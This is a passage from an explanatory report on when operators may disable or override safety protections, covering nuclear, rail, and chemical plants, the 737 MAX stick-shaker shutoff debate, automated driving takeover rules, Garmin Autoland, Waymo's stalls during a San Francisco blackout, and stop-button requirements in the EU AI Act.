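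The same group revised its judgment in 1992. It found that the operating rules had allowed the crew to block one of the shutdown signals at such low power, and that the lack of emergency cooling had played no part in the explosion. It put much more weight on the reactor's design. The control rods had graphite sections that could briefly increase the power as the rods entered the core, so pressing the emergency shutdown button probably helped set off the explosion. The group still criticized the crew for running the reactor with too few control rods inserted, and the plant for a culture of taking protections lightly.

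Chernobyl is therefore weak evidence that crews who break the rules cause disasters. A crew that has permission to disable a protection can still be in danger if the people who wrote the rules didn't understand the machine or hid what they knew.

### False alarms and trust

Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley defined the standard terms for these errors in *Humans and Automation* (1997). "Misuse" is relying on automation too much, for example by failing to monitor it. "Disuse" is neglecting or switching off automation that would help, and they name false alarms as a common cause. "Abuse" is when designers or managers automate a task without considering the effect on the people who work with the machine. A factory guard that makes setup impossible is arguably an example of abuse that leads to disuse.

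A collision at Chase, Maryland, in 1987 is an example of disuse. Somebody had used tape to muffle the warning whistle in the cab of a freight locomotive. The crew ran past a stop signal into the path of an Amtrak passenger train, and 16 people died.

Experiments show how false alarms can lead operators to disable protections without good cause. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave people a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were genuine, depending on the group. About nine in ten participants matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability, responding to roughly 75% of alarms when 75% were genuine. This works badly, even though it feels fair, because people who can't tell which alarms are genuine will then ignore a quarter of the real ones. If missing an emergency is much worse than responding unnecessarily, they should respond every time.

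Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled results from 20 studies of imperfect warning and diagnostic aids. Below a reliability of about 70%, people generally did worse with the aid than without it. The figure depends on the task, and laboratory participants risk less than pilots do. But the finding suggests that switching off a very unreliable warning may sometimes be sensible, and that calling every such act a violation hides a design fault.

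False alarms don't always destroy trust. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined about 500 conflict alerts at five US air traffic control centers. Nearly half were false, yet controllers at the centers with more false alerts were no slower to respond to real ones. They often acted before the alert sounded, because they could see the traffic. Similarly, many TCAS commands to level off come when controllers have separated the aircraft correctly, yet pilots follow them better than commands to climb or descend. A false alarm seems to do less damage when operators can see why it went off and can respond with little effort.

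Designers can also reduce the motive for disabling a protection by removing the nuisance it causes, whereas a stronger lock on the switch only makes disabling it harder. Airbus offers one function that reduces the number of TCAS commands in busy airspace and another that helps crews fly those that remain. In the German survey, 72% of respondents favored "intelligent" safeguards, such as cameras that distinguish a person from a machine part.

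### Permits for switching a protection off

Refineries and chemical plants require a permit to disable a protection. They can't ban the practice outright, because technicians have to test and repair protections while the plant runs. The international standard for these protections, IEC 61511, requires plants to control any temporary disconnection of a protection, called a bypass.

In a typical system, the person who wants the bypass writes down which protection it affects, why, and for how long. Someone authorized to do so, often from outside the shift, assesses the danger. The plant must then add a compensating measure, such as a second operator who watches an independent pressure gauge and can shut the process down by hand. The control room displays the bypass and logs it, and each shift gives the next a list of active bypasses. When the time runs out, the crew must restore the protection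 or apply again.

The time limit matters because the risk grows with every hour of bypass. Suppose a protection fails on 1 in 100 occasions when the plant needs it. If technicians also bypass it for 88 hours a year, which is 1% of the time, it will be unavailable on about 2 in 100 occasions, which doubles the risk. If an operator watching the plant would catch nine out of ten dangers during the bypass, the risk falls to about 1.1 in 100.

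A permit would have dealt with the problem at Southall, where the protection was already broken and nobody had to decide in a hurry. The railway would have had to add a compensating measure, such as a second person in the cab, or withdraw the train. For factory guards, a safe setup mode would help more, because a permit for every blocked tool would probably be too slow and workers would defeat the permit system as well.

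Permit systems also fail. On the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea in 1988, a crew had removed a pump's safety valve for maintenance. The platform had a permit system, but the night shift apparently didn't know the valve was missing and started the pump. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died.

In an emergency lasting seconds, operators have no time to apply for a permit. For example, a pilot reaching for the circuit breaker of a false stall warning can't wait for an engineer to sign one. A narrow rule is in effect a permit that engineers have approved in advance, and its entry conditions replace the risk assessment. The same procedure can include the compensating measure, such as assigning one pilot to watch the speed and pitch. Asking the other pilot to confirm the conditions aloud takes a few seconds, which the crew has in cruise but not in a dive near the ground.

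The time limit is harder to apply to aircraft. A factory can restore a guard automatically when the task ends, but an aircraft that restored a falsely activated protection after five minutes might push the nose down again without warning. Either the crew has to decide when to restore it, or the computer must first confirm that the sensor is working again.

A log is the easiest part to keep because the aircraft can record every use of the switch automatically. With recordings of every flight, an airline could also count how often the entry conditions were met and the crew rightly or wrongly did nothing. Airbus couldn't do this for its 2014 procedure. On its page *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS)*, the airlines' trade association IATA already urges carriers to monitor responses to TCAS this way and to use the revised method.

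## False stall warnings: an off switch or a better sensor

Before the 737 MAX could return to service, regulators had to decide whether to let pilots silence a false stall warning. Canada and the EU wrote a procedure for it, while the United States and Brazil refused. The US Congress has since required every MAX to have both a way to shut the warning off and a system that detects bad sensor data before the warning starts.

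### Why the shaking doesn't stop

The 737 has one angle-of-attack vane on each side of its nose. Separate computers process the two signals, a layout that EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) traces to the aircraft's original design. Each side has its own stick shaker. Unlike the reactor's pressure channels, the two vanes don't have to agree before a shaker activates, so a vane stuck at a high angle can keep its shaker running until the aircraft lands.

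The redesigned MCAS compares the readings from the two vanes, but only to decide whether MCAS may activate. The FAA (2020) left the rest of the air data system unchanged. After a vane fails, a MAX with the new software no longer repeatedly trims its nose down, but its control column still shakes.

The MAX had no switch for the shaker, so a pilot could stop it only by pulling its circuit breaker, a button on a panel behind the seats, to cut the power. This disables the protection on that shaker's side until someone pushes the button back in. According to Aviation Week's *EASA’s MAX Return Proposal Adds Nuisance Stick-Shaker Disabling Procedure*, it also removes the effect of elevator feel shift, which makes the column heavier to help the pilot recognize a stall. The extra weight discourages the pilot from pulling in a real stall, but during a false warning it is another force to fight, so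 removing it helps the pilot.

Switching off a stick shaker that is giving a false stall warning leaves the shaker on the other side working. If the false warning is left on, pilots may not notice a real one, because the two control columns are linked and either shaker shakes both.

### The case for silencing it

Aviation Week's *Transport Canada To Unground Boeing 737 MAX On Jan. 20* reports that Transport Canada's test pilots found in a simulator that the constant noise and vibration of a false stall warning was "a significant impediment" to safe operation for the rest of the flight. The regulator gave captains the option of stopping the warning by pulling its circuit breaker, but its *Government of Canada introduces additional requirements to allow for the return to* (2021) adds that aircraft without this option are not inherently unsafe. In EASA's simulator tests, the original procedure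 for unreliable airspeed overloaded crews, so EASA revised it and included pulling the breaker.

EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2021-0039* (2021) puts the step late in that checklist. The crew first disconnects the autopilot and automatic thrust and sets a standard pitch and engine power, which with the flaps up is 4 degrees nose-up and 75%. They then look for a reliable airspeed. If none is obvious, they compare each display with a table and distrust any that differs by more than 20 knots. The pilot may deactivate a "nuisance" shaker only after these steps, and only the one that is active. Colored caps mark the two breakers.

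The checklist doesn't define "nuisance", so the pilot still has to judge whether the warning is false. But the earlier steps supply most of the evidence, because an aircraft at normal pitch and power, with a reliable airspeed reading well above stall speed, should not be stalling. Putting those steps first largely serves the purpose of a written entry condition.

Nicholas Robinson, Canada's head of civil aviation, argued that following an established procedure is better than reacting on the spot, according to Arab News' *Debate over pulling fuses widens regulatory cracks on 737 MAX* (2020). Tim Perry, president of the pilots' union ALPA Canada, called pulling breakers outdated unless a checklist directs it, but he backed this procedure, saying the union had evaluated it thoroughly and considered it safe.

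### The case against

Several pilots' unions, Ethiopian Airlines and the United Arab Emirates' regulator asked the FAA for a similar step. The FAA tried one and decided against it. It concluded that a false stick-shaker warning may distract a crew but does not affect their control of the aircraft. It also concluded that the new software had removed the repeated trimming, which was the largest source of excess workload. Some pilots could not easily reach the breakers from their normal seated position. The extra steps would also lengthen an already long checklist, and a pilot might pull the wrong breaker.

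AIN's *EASA Issues Proposed AD for 737 Max Return to Flight* (2020) explains that the FAA classed a false stick shaker warning as a "major" failure effect, which is less severe than "hazardous". Before the accidents, Boeing had also rated a false MCAS activation as "major". That rating is easier to defend for the stick shaker because it doesn't move the aircraft.

According to AVweb's *Stick Shaker Disagreement Threatens MAX Consensus*, US officials also reportedly feared that letting pilots shut off safety systems would set a dangerous precedent. The six misuses of the Airbus procedure give that fear some support, although the Canadian rule lets pilots shut off only a stall warning, and a duplicate warning keeps working.

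Aviation Week reports that the FAA's operations experts supported the breaker step, while its certification experts opposed it. Administrator Steve Dickson, a former 737 pilot who had experienced the failure in a simulator, sided with the certification experts.

The European and US tests don't directly contradict each other. EASA found that the old procedure created too much workload and then changed several parts of it, so its result can't show how much of the benefit came from silencing the shaker. The FAA tested the new software and judged the remaining workload acceptable. Comparing how many mistakes crews made with and without the breaker step would settle whether the step is needed, but neither regulator's account includes that comparison.

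Pilots could still pull the breaker despite the FAA's refusal. The Southwest Airlines pilots' union objected that US pilots would have to rely on the captain's emergency authority to do it. The choice was therefore between giving pilots a written procedure and leaving them to improvise. Most of the FAA's objections apply even more strongly to a pilot who has no instructions and is searching for an unmarked breaker.

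A better argument for the FAA is that a written step will make pilots pull breakers more often. If it makes them ten times as likely to pull a breaker but halves the share of pulls that are mistaken, they will still make five times as many mistakes.

*Loss of Control Related to Angle of Attack* (2026), from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, includes the sentence "Stall warnings should not be suppressed during flight." Taken literally, this rules out the Canadian procedure. But the sentence appears in a passage about how cockpits should present angle-of-attack information, which doesn't discuss false warnings, so it is weak evidence that IFALPA considered the Canadian procedure and rejected it.

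### What crews have done

Boeing studied 27 stick-shaker incidents on 737s since 2001 and found that crews had pulled a breaker in one of them, according to Arab News. The practice was evidently uncommon, although with so few incidents the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 19%. The figure doesn't show whether the other 26 crews thought of pulling the breaker or would have flown better without the alarm, or how often crews would pull one if a checklist offered the option.

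The accident that people cite against pulling circuit breakers began with a fault in the system that limits how far the rudder can move, not with a stall warning. Indonesia AirAsia Flight 8501, an Airbus A320, crashed in the Karimata Strait on December 28, 2014, killing 162 people. A cracked solder joint had interrupted the rudder system. AIN's *Faulty Rudder Control, Pilots' Response Led to AirAsia Crash* (2015) reports that the aircraft had 23 problems with this system that year, and that it set off four alerts in about 14 minutes on the last flight.

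The crew followed the procedure after the first three alerts but not after the fourth, an Indonesian investigator told The Jakarta Post (2015). The flight recorder then recorded an electrical interruption consistent with someone resetting the circuit breakers of the computers that control the rudder functions. The investigator acknowledged there was no concrete proof, such as a video, that a pilot had pulled one.

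The interruption disconnected the autopilot and changed the flight control logic. According to Flying's *AirAsia QZ8501 Crash*, nine seconds passed before a pilot made a manual input, and the aircraft then climbed rapidly. It stalled and never recovered.

KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2015), the official Indonesian account, shows that one of the breakers was behind the first officer's seat. The captain would have had to get up to reset it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *AirAsia crash investigation*. KNKT also lists a breaker reset on December 25 after a fault in the same type of computer, but the aircraft was then on the ground, where losing the autopilot does no harm.

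French and Indonesian investigators disagreed about how far the apparent reset went against the manual. The accident supports Canada's argument against improvisation if the manual clearly prohibited the reset, and supports clearer rules if the manual was ambiguous. The physical difficulty of reaching a breaker supports the FAA in either case. But the AirAsia crew was apparently trying to fix a fault by cutting power to computers that helped fly the aircraft, whereas a 737 pilot who silences one shaker keeps the same flight controls. The accident is therefore weaker evidence about false stall warnings than about the hidden effects of breakers, which the European checklist at least states in writing.

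### Rejecting the reading before the warning starts

The fourth view is that the aircraft should detect its own bad data, so that crews don't have to make this decision. Airbus's watchdog checks whether the aircraft's behavior fits the protection's action. Boeing's new system checks the vanes themselves.

Commenters had asked the FAA for something similar in 2020. They pointed out that on the Ethiopian flight, the left vane's heater failed at the same time as its reading jumped. Either event alone might have another cause, but together they strongly suggest a broken vane. The FAA replied that its regulations did not require a system to combine such evidence. It also declined to require a third sensor, because the aircraft can fly and land safely without MCAS. However, the stick shaker can still give a false stall warning when MCAS is off.

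EASA took a different approach, agreeing with Boeing on an improved system that would enter production on the 737-10, the longest MAX, and later go into the MAX aircraft already flying. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes five software monitors that check whether the vanes respond as expected, and gives three examples of what they look for:

- As the nose rises at takeoff, both vanes should briefly swing to a high angle.
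- Once the aircraft has enough speed, the airflow should push them back to near zero.
- After a bird strike, a damaged vane may jump to a very high angle and lose the current that keeps it free of ice.

If a vane fails a check, the software stops its reading from reaching other systems or replaces it with a default value. The pilots' displays show "AOA FAIL" and name the left or right side. Checking a vane against how it should behave can identify the bad one, which comparing the two vanes cannot do. The crew no longer has to find the bad vane with a long checklist while the column shakes.

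US law calls the system "synthetic", meaning it can estimate the angle of attack from other measurements. In wings-level flight through still air, the simplest estimate is the nose's angle above the horizon minus the climb angle. An aircraft flying at 250 knots and climbing at 2,500 feet per minute has a climb angle of about 6 degrees. If its nose is 10 degrees above the horizon, its angle of attack is about 4 degrees, so a vane reading of 74.5 degrees must be wrong.

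Smaller errors are harder to catch. At the same speed, an updraft of 1,000 feet per minute changes the true angle of attack by about 2 degrees without changing the estimate. The check must allow differences of that size, or it will reject working vanes in rough air. A vane frozen at a believable angle, like those on the A321 from Bilbao, could stay within that margin for a while.

The estimate also needs inputs that the faulty vane hasn't corrupted. On the 737, a bad vane can distort the displayed airspeed and altitude too, because the computers use its reading to calculate them. IFALPA wants angle-of-attack information on all aircraft to be independent of the air data system.

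### When the check itself is wrong

If the monitors miss a bad vane, the shaker starts and the crew still has to deal with a false stall warning. The monitors can also reject a good vane, and the shaker on that side may then stay still in a real stall. The "AOA FAIL" message shows which side has lost its data, and the other vane should still be able to trigger a warning.

Boeing says its engineers searched several million flight records from the MAX and the previous 737, found every sensor failure, and concluded that the monitors would have caught all of them. This is encouraging, but Boeing doesn't say how many failures there were. If there were 30, catching all of them would still be compatible with missing up to about 10% of future failures. The test is also less convincing if the engineers used the same failures to design the monitors. On Qantas Flight 72, a filter that could handle the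 patterns of bad data its designers knew about let a different one through. Boeing also doesn't say how often the monitors would wrongly reject a healthy vane, although the millions of ordinary flights would be good data for estimating this.

The redesign of MCAS limits the harm if its sensor check fails, so the check doesn't have to be perfect. If one vane's electrical circuit fails and the computer detects the failure, MCAS uses the other vane alone for the rest of the flight, with no second reading to compare. A second, undetected failure could then trigger MCAS falsely. The FAA considers that combination extremely improbable, and it found in tests that the new limits on MCAS would keep the aircraft controllable anyway.

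As a backup, Boeing's new system lets pilots turn off the shaker with a physical switch, which is easier to find than a breaker. Nate Bement, a Boeing engineering manager, says that if a fault gets past the monitors, pilots can silence a "persistent" shaker, work through the checklist more easily, and determine the aircraft's condition.

Bement's description explains the purpose of the switch but doesn't fully specify when to use it. The crew can observe that a warning is "persistent", but they would need to diagnose the fault to know that it "got past the monitors". Bement also has the crew silence the shaker to help them find out what is wrong, whereas EASA's breaker procedure has them look for a reliable airspeed first.

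Good monitors make this order more important. Suppose 90 of every 100 persistent warnings are false without them. If the monitors stop 99% of the false ones, about 1 false warning remains for every 10 genuine ones. A pilot who has learned to treat a persistent shaker as a nuisance will then usually be wrong. IFALPA's sentence is therefore more persuasive for aircraft with these monitors.

A safer rule would require the crew to treat the first warning as real and lower the nose. They could use the switch only if the shaker continued at a known safe pitch and power, with a reliable airspeed well above the stall. Lowering the nose should end a genuine warning but not one caused by a jammed vane, so this first response also tests the sensor. Near the ground, the aircraft may be too low for this test, and the crew would have to leave the warning on and put up with the noise.

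The overspeed warning needs its own condition, a reliable airspeed below the limit, because a reading safely above the stall doesn't show whether the aircraft is flying too fast. In 2020 the FAA turned down a request for a way to silence this warning, calling the request unrelated to the fault the agency was correcting.

### What US law now requires

In December 2022, Congress superseded the FAA's position with Section 501 of the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2023, which requires every MAX eventually to have the synthetic angle-of-attack system and a means to shut off stall and overspeed warnings, or equivalent changes. The law tied the deadlines to the certification of the 737-10, which had not yet happened. The FAA told airlines in *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* that Boeing must pay for the changes.

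On December 15, 2025, the FAA published *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025), its plan for carrying out the law. The agency would evaluate the changes on the 737-10 first, then on the other MAX models, and then monitor Boeing and the airlines to make sure they met the deadlines. Neither the plan nor the accompanying advice to airlines specifies when a pilot may use the shutoff. The airlines are to assess the risks of the new equipment and add it to their procedures.

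*FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA certified the 737-10 on October 20, 2026, which set the deadlines for the changes. From October 2027, the FAA may not issue a first airworthiness certificate to any MAX whose design lacks the changes. From October 2029, nobody may operate a MAX without them. Airlines can fit them earlier, once the FAA has approved the changes for each model and Boeing has issued the instructions.

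Canada had wanted this sequence from the start, with the breaker as an interim measure and a proper override to follow, according to Canadian Aviator's *TC Wants MAX Stick Shaker Shutoff*. But the law requires airlines to retrofit only the MAX, although EASA found that the previous generation of 737s also relies heavily on crews to manage the failure of a single vane.

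## Taking control back from automated vehicles and AI systems

Boeing's monitors can detect a faulty vane because engineers know how a working one moves. Software that learns to drive or steer from examples is harder to check because nobody has written down which situations it can handle. Those situations are implicit in its training data, as Christensen, Tufte and colleagues explain in *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025). Waymo, which runs driverless taxis ("robotaxis") in a growing number of US cities, has had this problem. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that its cars keep encountering situations they aren't prepared for.

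Engineers can't write a procedure for every fault in an automated vehicle or AI system, but they can decide whether the operator or the machine must detect trouble, and how long the operator has to respond. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of remote ship operator. One monitors incoming information and decides when to take over, while the other stays on standby until the ship requests a takeover. When the machine requests the handoff, it has to detect its own trouble, and the operator only has to respond in time. An operator who initiates the handoff may have to recognize the problem when the machine gives no sign of it.

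### The takeover request in automated lane keeping

The best-known rule for requested handoffs is *UN Regulation No. 157*, which covers automated lane keeping. It comes from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the international forum for vehicle rules. According to Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, the system drives the car on motorway-type roads without the driver having to steer or brake. The regulation originally limited the system to 60 km/h, but an amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) raised the limit to 130 km/h.

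When the car reaches a situation it can't handle, it issues a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand. If the driver was using a built-in screen for something else, the screen's content disappears at once, as UNECE explains. The request must intensify within 4 seconds, and the car keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car starts a fallback maneuver, normally at least 10 seconds after the request began. It turns on its hazard lights and brakes to a stop, normally at no more than 4 meters per second squared. After a severe failure, the car may start this maneuver immediately.

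If the automated system can predict that it will have to stop driving, for example because the motorway ends, it must request a driver takeover early enough for the car to halt before that point. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 360 meters in 10 seconds and needs about 165 more to brake, so the request must come at least 525 meters ahead.

The driver can also take over without being asked. Drivers can override the system's speed control by braking harder than it does, and its steering by turning the wheel with enough force to pass a threshold, which prevents an accidental bump from counting. The car may still weaken or ignore an input that would cause an imminent collision. After a takeover request, holding the wheel ends the automatic driving only if the car also detects that the driver is paying attention.

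The same forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs notes that the fallback requirements were among the parts that changed late in drafting. The international motoring federation FIA wants regulators everywhere to define the "fallback user", the person who must respond to a request, in the same way. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* adds that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving. Billings made much the same argument about pilots and authority.

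### Why an average takeover time is a poor limit

Ten seconds is more than drivers typically need to take back control, but some need longer. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 drivers resume control in a simulator at motorway speed, with no emergency. The drivers either monitored the car or read a newspaper until a signal prompted them to take over. They typically needed about four and a half seconds when monitoring and six when reading, but individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

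An average doesn't show this spread. Suppose every driver in one group takes 6 seconds, while in another group nine out of ten take 5 seconds and the tenth takes 15. Both groups average 6 seconds, but with a 10-second limit the first group never misses a request and the second misses one in ten. A designer needs to know how many people will be too slow, which can't be worked out from the mean alone.

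Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (2019). They found that drivers took longer to take over when they had a device in their hands or were looking away from the road, and less time when the situation was urgent or they had already practiced a takeover. Many experiments repeat the takeover several times in an hour, so their participants are better prepared than an owner who has to take over twice a year. The owner may also have lost some driving skill, as Bainbridge would have predicted.

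Merat and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after taking over from automation. Under a rule based only on how soon a driver's hand reaches the wheel, some of these drivers will count as successes while they are still weaving.

The UN rule allows for slow drivers because the car must wait at least 10 seconds after a takeover request before it begins the fallback, and it can then stop without the driver. But stopping in a motorway lane is safer than driving on blindly only if the cars behind also stop.

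### The pilots who left Autoland on

Garmin's Autoland is meant for a small aircraft whose pilot can no longer fly. It picks an airport, flies there, lands, and shuts down the engines. A passenger can start it with a button, and it also starts by itself if the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft or the cabin loses pressure.

Garmin Autoland was first used in an emergency on December 20, 2025, on a King Air flying from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. The cabin lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet, and Autoland took over. Both pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, but they left the system on, and it landed the aircraft near Denver. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) quotes the operator's chief executive, Chris Townsley, who said they did so because the aircraft was in icing clouds over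 mountains, they didn't know why the pressure had failed, and Autoland was "binary (all-or-nothing)". The pilots watched the system and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned.

This is the company's account, and the pilots had not spoken publicly when the training magazine article discussed below appeared. The FAA's statement, reported in ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (2025), confirms that the system activated and adds that the pilot had lost contact with air traffic control, but it doesn't assess the crew's decision.

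The activation is hard to classify because the pressure sensor read correctly, but the danger Autoland guards against, an aircraft with nobody able to fly it, was absent. The designers had used cabin pressure as a stand-in for the pilots' condition. Leaving the system on also had drawbacks, since it repeatedly broadcast a false report of "pilot incapacitation" and controllers closed the airport to other traffic.

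In *He Says, She Says*, pilot trainers Joe and Deanna Casey disagree about a crew's decision to let the automation handle an emergency. Joe Casey has run thousands of pressure-loss exercises and finds that the pilots who do best take hold of the controls first, while the worst start by pressing buttons. He worries less about this crew than about other pilots learning to let the automation handle it. Deanna Casey thinks the decision was right but not the only right one. She would probably have taken over, and she expects future training to tell conscious crews to switch the system off so they can choose the runway and talk to controllers.

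The safe landing doesn't show that the crew was right to leave the system on, because they might have landed just as safely by hand. There is also no record of similar cases, since Joe Casey estimates that aircraft with Autoland had flown about 250,000 hours before the first known emergency activation. The design made the choice harder than necessary, because the crew apparently couldn't correct a false radio message without also giving up the automatic descent. A written rule could require crews to leave the system on until the aircraft reaches air they can breathe, and then to take over if a pilot is alert, knows where the aircraft is, and has a usable radio.

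### Robotaxis waiting for an answer

On the same day, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote worker and wait for confirmation before going. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the worker gives advice but does not take control of the car.

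Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days later, reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m. and that it suspended service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, and after more than 96% of these the car drove on by itself. Some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as traffic.

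San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA) gives a harsher account, saying that at least three cars hindered emergency services. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and responders once waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. SFCTA also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have counted each stop as a separate car. Its count of at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve matches the remaining 4% in Waymo's filing.

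Remote help broke down because the cars all needed it at once. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo employs 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars. That can be plenty when cars get confused independently. But when many cars need help together, staffing for the average number of requests fails in the same way as a limit based on the average driver. If, for illustration, 20 operators on duty can each answer two requests a minute and 50 requests arrive every minute, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, a new request has 300 others ahead of it and waits seven and a half minutes.

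The cars' default of stopping and waiting made the delay worse. One stopped car usually does little harm, but hundreds can block a city. Stanford CIS, the university's internet law center, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the jam could require moving particular cars first. Remote workers can't easily do that if they handle each car separately.

Nobody had agreed in advance on when the city could have the cars removed. Mayor Daniel Lurie told reporters that he had phoned Waymo's chief executive after hearing that cars were blocking emergency vehicles, and that the company complied.

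Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests about dead signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out so that its cars send fewer confirmation requests there. In effect, the company now relaxes a protection under a written condition. But that condition covers only blackouts, and the next disruptions had other causes. After gridlock involving Waymo cars on July 4, 2026, Lurie asked for statewide robotaxi standards for emergencies and major events (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November the company paused service in the city again because its cars had caused traffic jams on flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

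### One operator, several ships

Shipping companies also hope to have one person on shore supervise several vessels. The evidence so far, summarized by Christensen and colleagues, is thin. In the first experiments with highly automated inland vessels, takeovers could be expected to take more than 20 seconds, even in simplified scenarios. A survey about ordinary merchant ships suggests that officers may need minutes, partly because they have to walk to the controls. In one controlled study, operators performed worse when supervising three vessels than one, and the outcome also depended on whether they had 20 or 60 seconds to respond.

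Ships usually move slowly enough to allow such delays, but they still need to be kept safe in the meantime. Christensen and colleagues built a system to do this. After an alert, an AI model interprets camera images and either holds the ship's position or chooses a short, cautious movement from paths that software has already checked for open water. The operator can override it at any moment with a joystick. Models that responded in under 10 seconds interpreted the scenes nearly as well as slower ones. The team tested the system on only 40 harbor scenes and ran the full sequence live on the water, which is enough to show that the idea can work but too little to estimate how often it would fail.

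This fallback is more flexible than a robotaxi's stop because the model can move the ship away from a fire. But the model is a second learned system that can be wrong, so it can choose only from paths that software has checked in advance.

### A threshold for stepping in

In *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, Banik and Hovakimyan (2026) try to calculate when a person should take control from a machine. Taking over carries a penalty *h* for the person, such as the attention it requires or the risk during the switch. An attempt to override succeeds with probability *p*, which represents how likely the person is to intervene. A coordinated handoff always works but adds a penalty *a* for the machine.

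Let *D* be the extra cost of leaving the machine in control from now on. An override attempt saves *pD* on average and costs *h*, so it is worth making when *D* is at least *h*/*p*. An agreed handoff also saves the part that a failed attempt would lose, (1 − *p*)*D*, but it costs *a* more. The attempt is therefore the better choice as long as *D* is at most *a*/(1 − *p*). Both conditions can hold only if

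*p* ≥ *h*/(*h* + *a*)

With the paper's values of 0.3 for *h* and 0.2 for *a*, the threshold is 0.6. A person with a *p* of 0.7 should override when *D* is between about 0.43 and 0.67. Below that range the machine should keep control, and above it the person and the machine should agree on a handoff. When *p* is 0.5, there is no range of *D* in which the person should override.

The formula looks like the expected-cost threshold used earlier for the Airbus procedure, but *p* describes the person, whereas that threshold concerned how likely the protection was to be wrong. The model also assumes that the person and the machine share the same goal and have full information about the costs. A machine that hasn't detected its own fault won't accept a handoff, so the comparison with *a* drops out. Overriding is then worthwhile whenever *D* exceeds *h*/*p*, even for someone below the 0.6 threshold.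 At a *p* of 0.3, for example, *D* would have to exceed 1. The 0.6 threshold is therefore least useful for faults the machine hasn't detected, which are the ones an operator most needs to catch.

Banik and Hovakimyan tested the model on a simulated drone that moves only up and down, with a simulated human whose *p* followed a fixed schedule. Their policy had a total penalty of 40.5, compared with 43.2 when the human always flew and 45.6 when the machine always did, reductions of 6% and 11%. The paper's conclusion gives 35% and 47%, which its results don't support. No real person took part, so nobody yet knows what *p* is for an actual operator or whether it stays steady enough to measure.

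### A stop button and when to press it

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to bring it to a safe halt with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

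The Act leaves cars, aircraft, trains and marine equipment mostly to their own safety laws, which are to take requirements like those in Article 14 into account in future. Article 14 applies directly to other systems, such as AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic or the electricity supply. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for uses like these, and August 2, 2027 for AI built into regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, so anyone relying on the original dates should check the amended text.

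A requirement to provide a stop control doesn't specify when to use it. The draft international code for autonomous ships has the same gap, since it requires only that people be able to override the navigation system "at all times". *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) puts the authority to override and the allocation of control during operation in separate categories, and a design can satisfy the first without settling the second. The AI Act comes closest to setting a condition in another article, which requires organizations to suspend a system when they have reason to consider that it presents a risk. This condition is about as vague as "sufficient cause" in the NRC's first bulletin after Three Mile Island.

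A "safe state" is hard to define. A robot arm can usually stop safely, but an aircraft in flight can't, and a robotaxi that stops in an intersection may block an ambulance.

Outcome-based conditions could fill part of this gap, since operators can apply them without knowing what has gone wrong inside the software. A robotaxi company could stop sending cars into a district once its staff can't answer new requests within, say, two minutes. This rule would cover a blackout, a flood or a street party, and in San Francisco it might have taken effect well before 5:55 p.m. It would work much worse for single cars, because sending someone to every car that stopped for two minutes would have meant about 25 trips for each car that had to be retrieved.

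Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give an example in which such a condition doesn't identify the cause of a failure. A robot closes its gripper and misses a cup. It may have had an outdated estimate of the cup's position, chosen a bad grip, or moved too late. The miss is reason enough to pause the robot, but choosing the right correction requires diagnosing the cause, as in some reactor emergencies.

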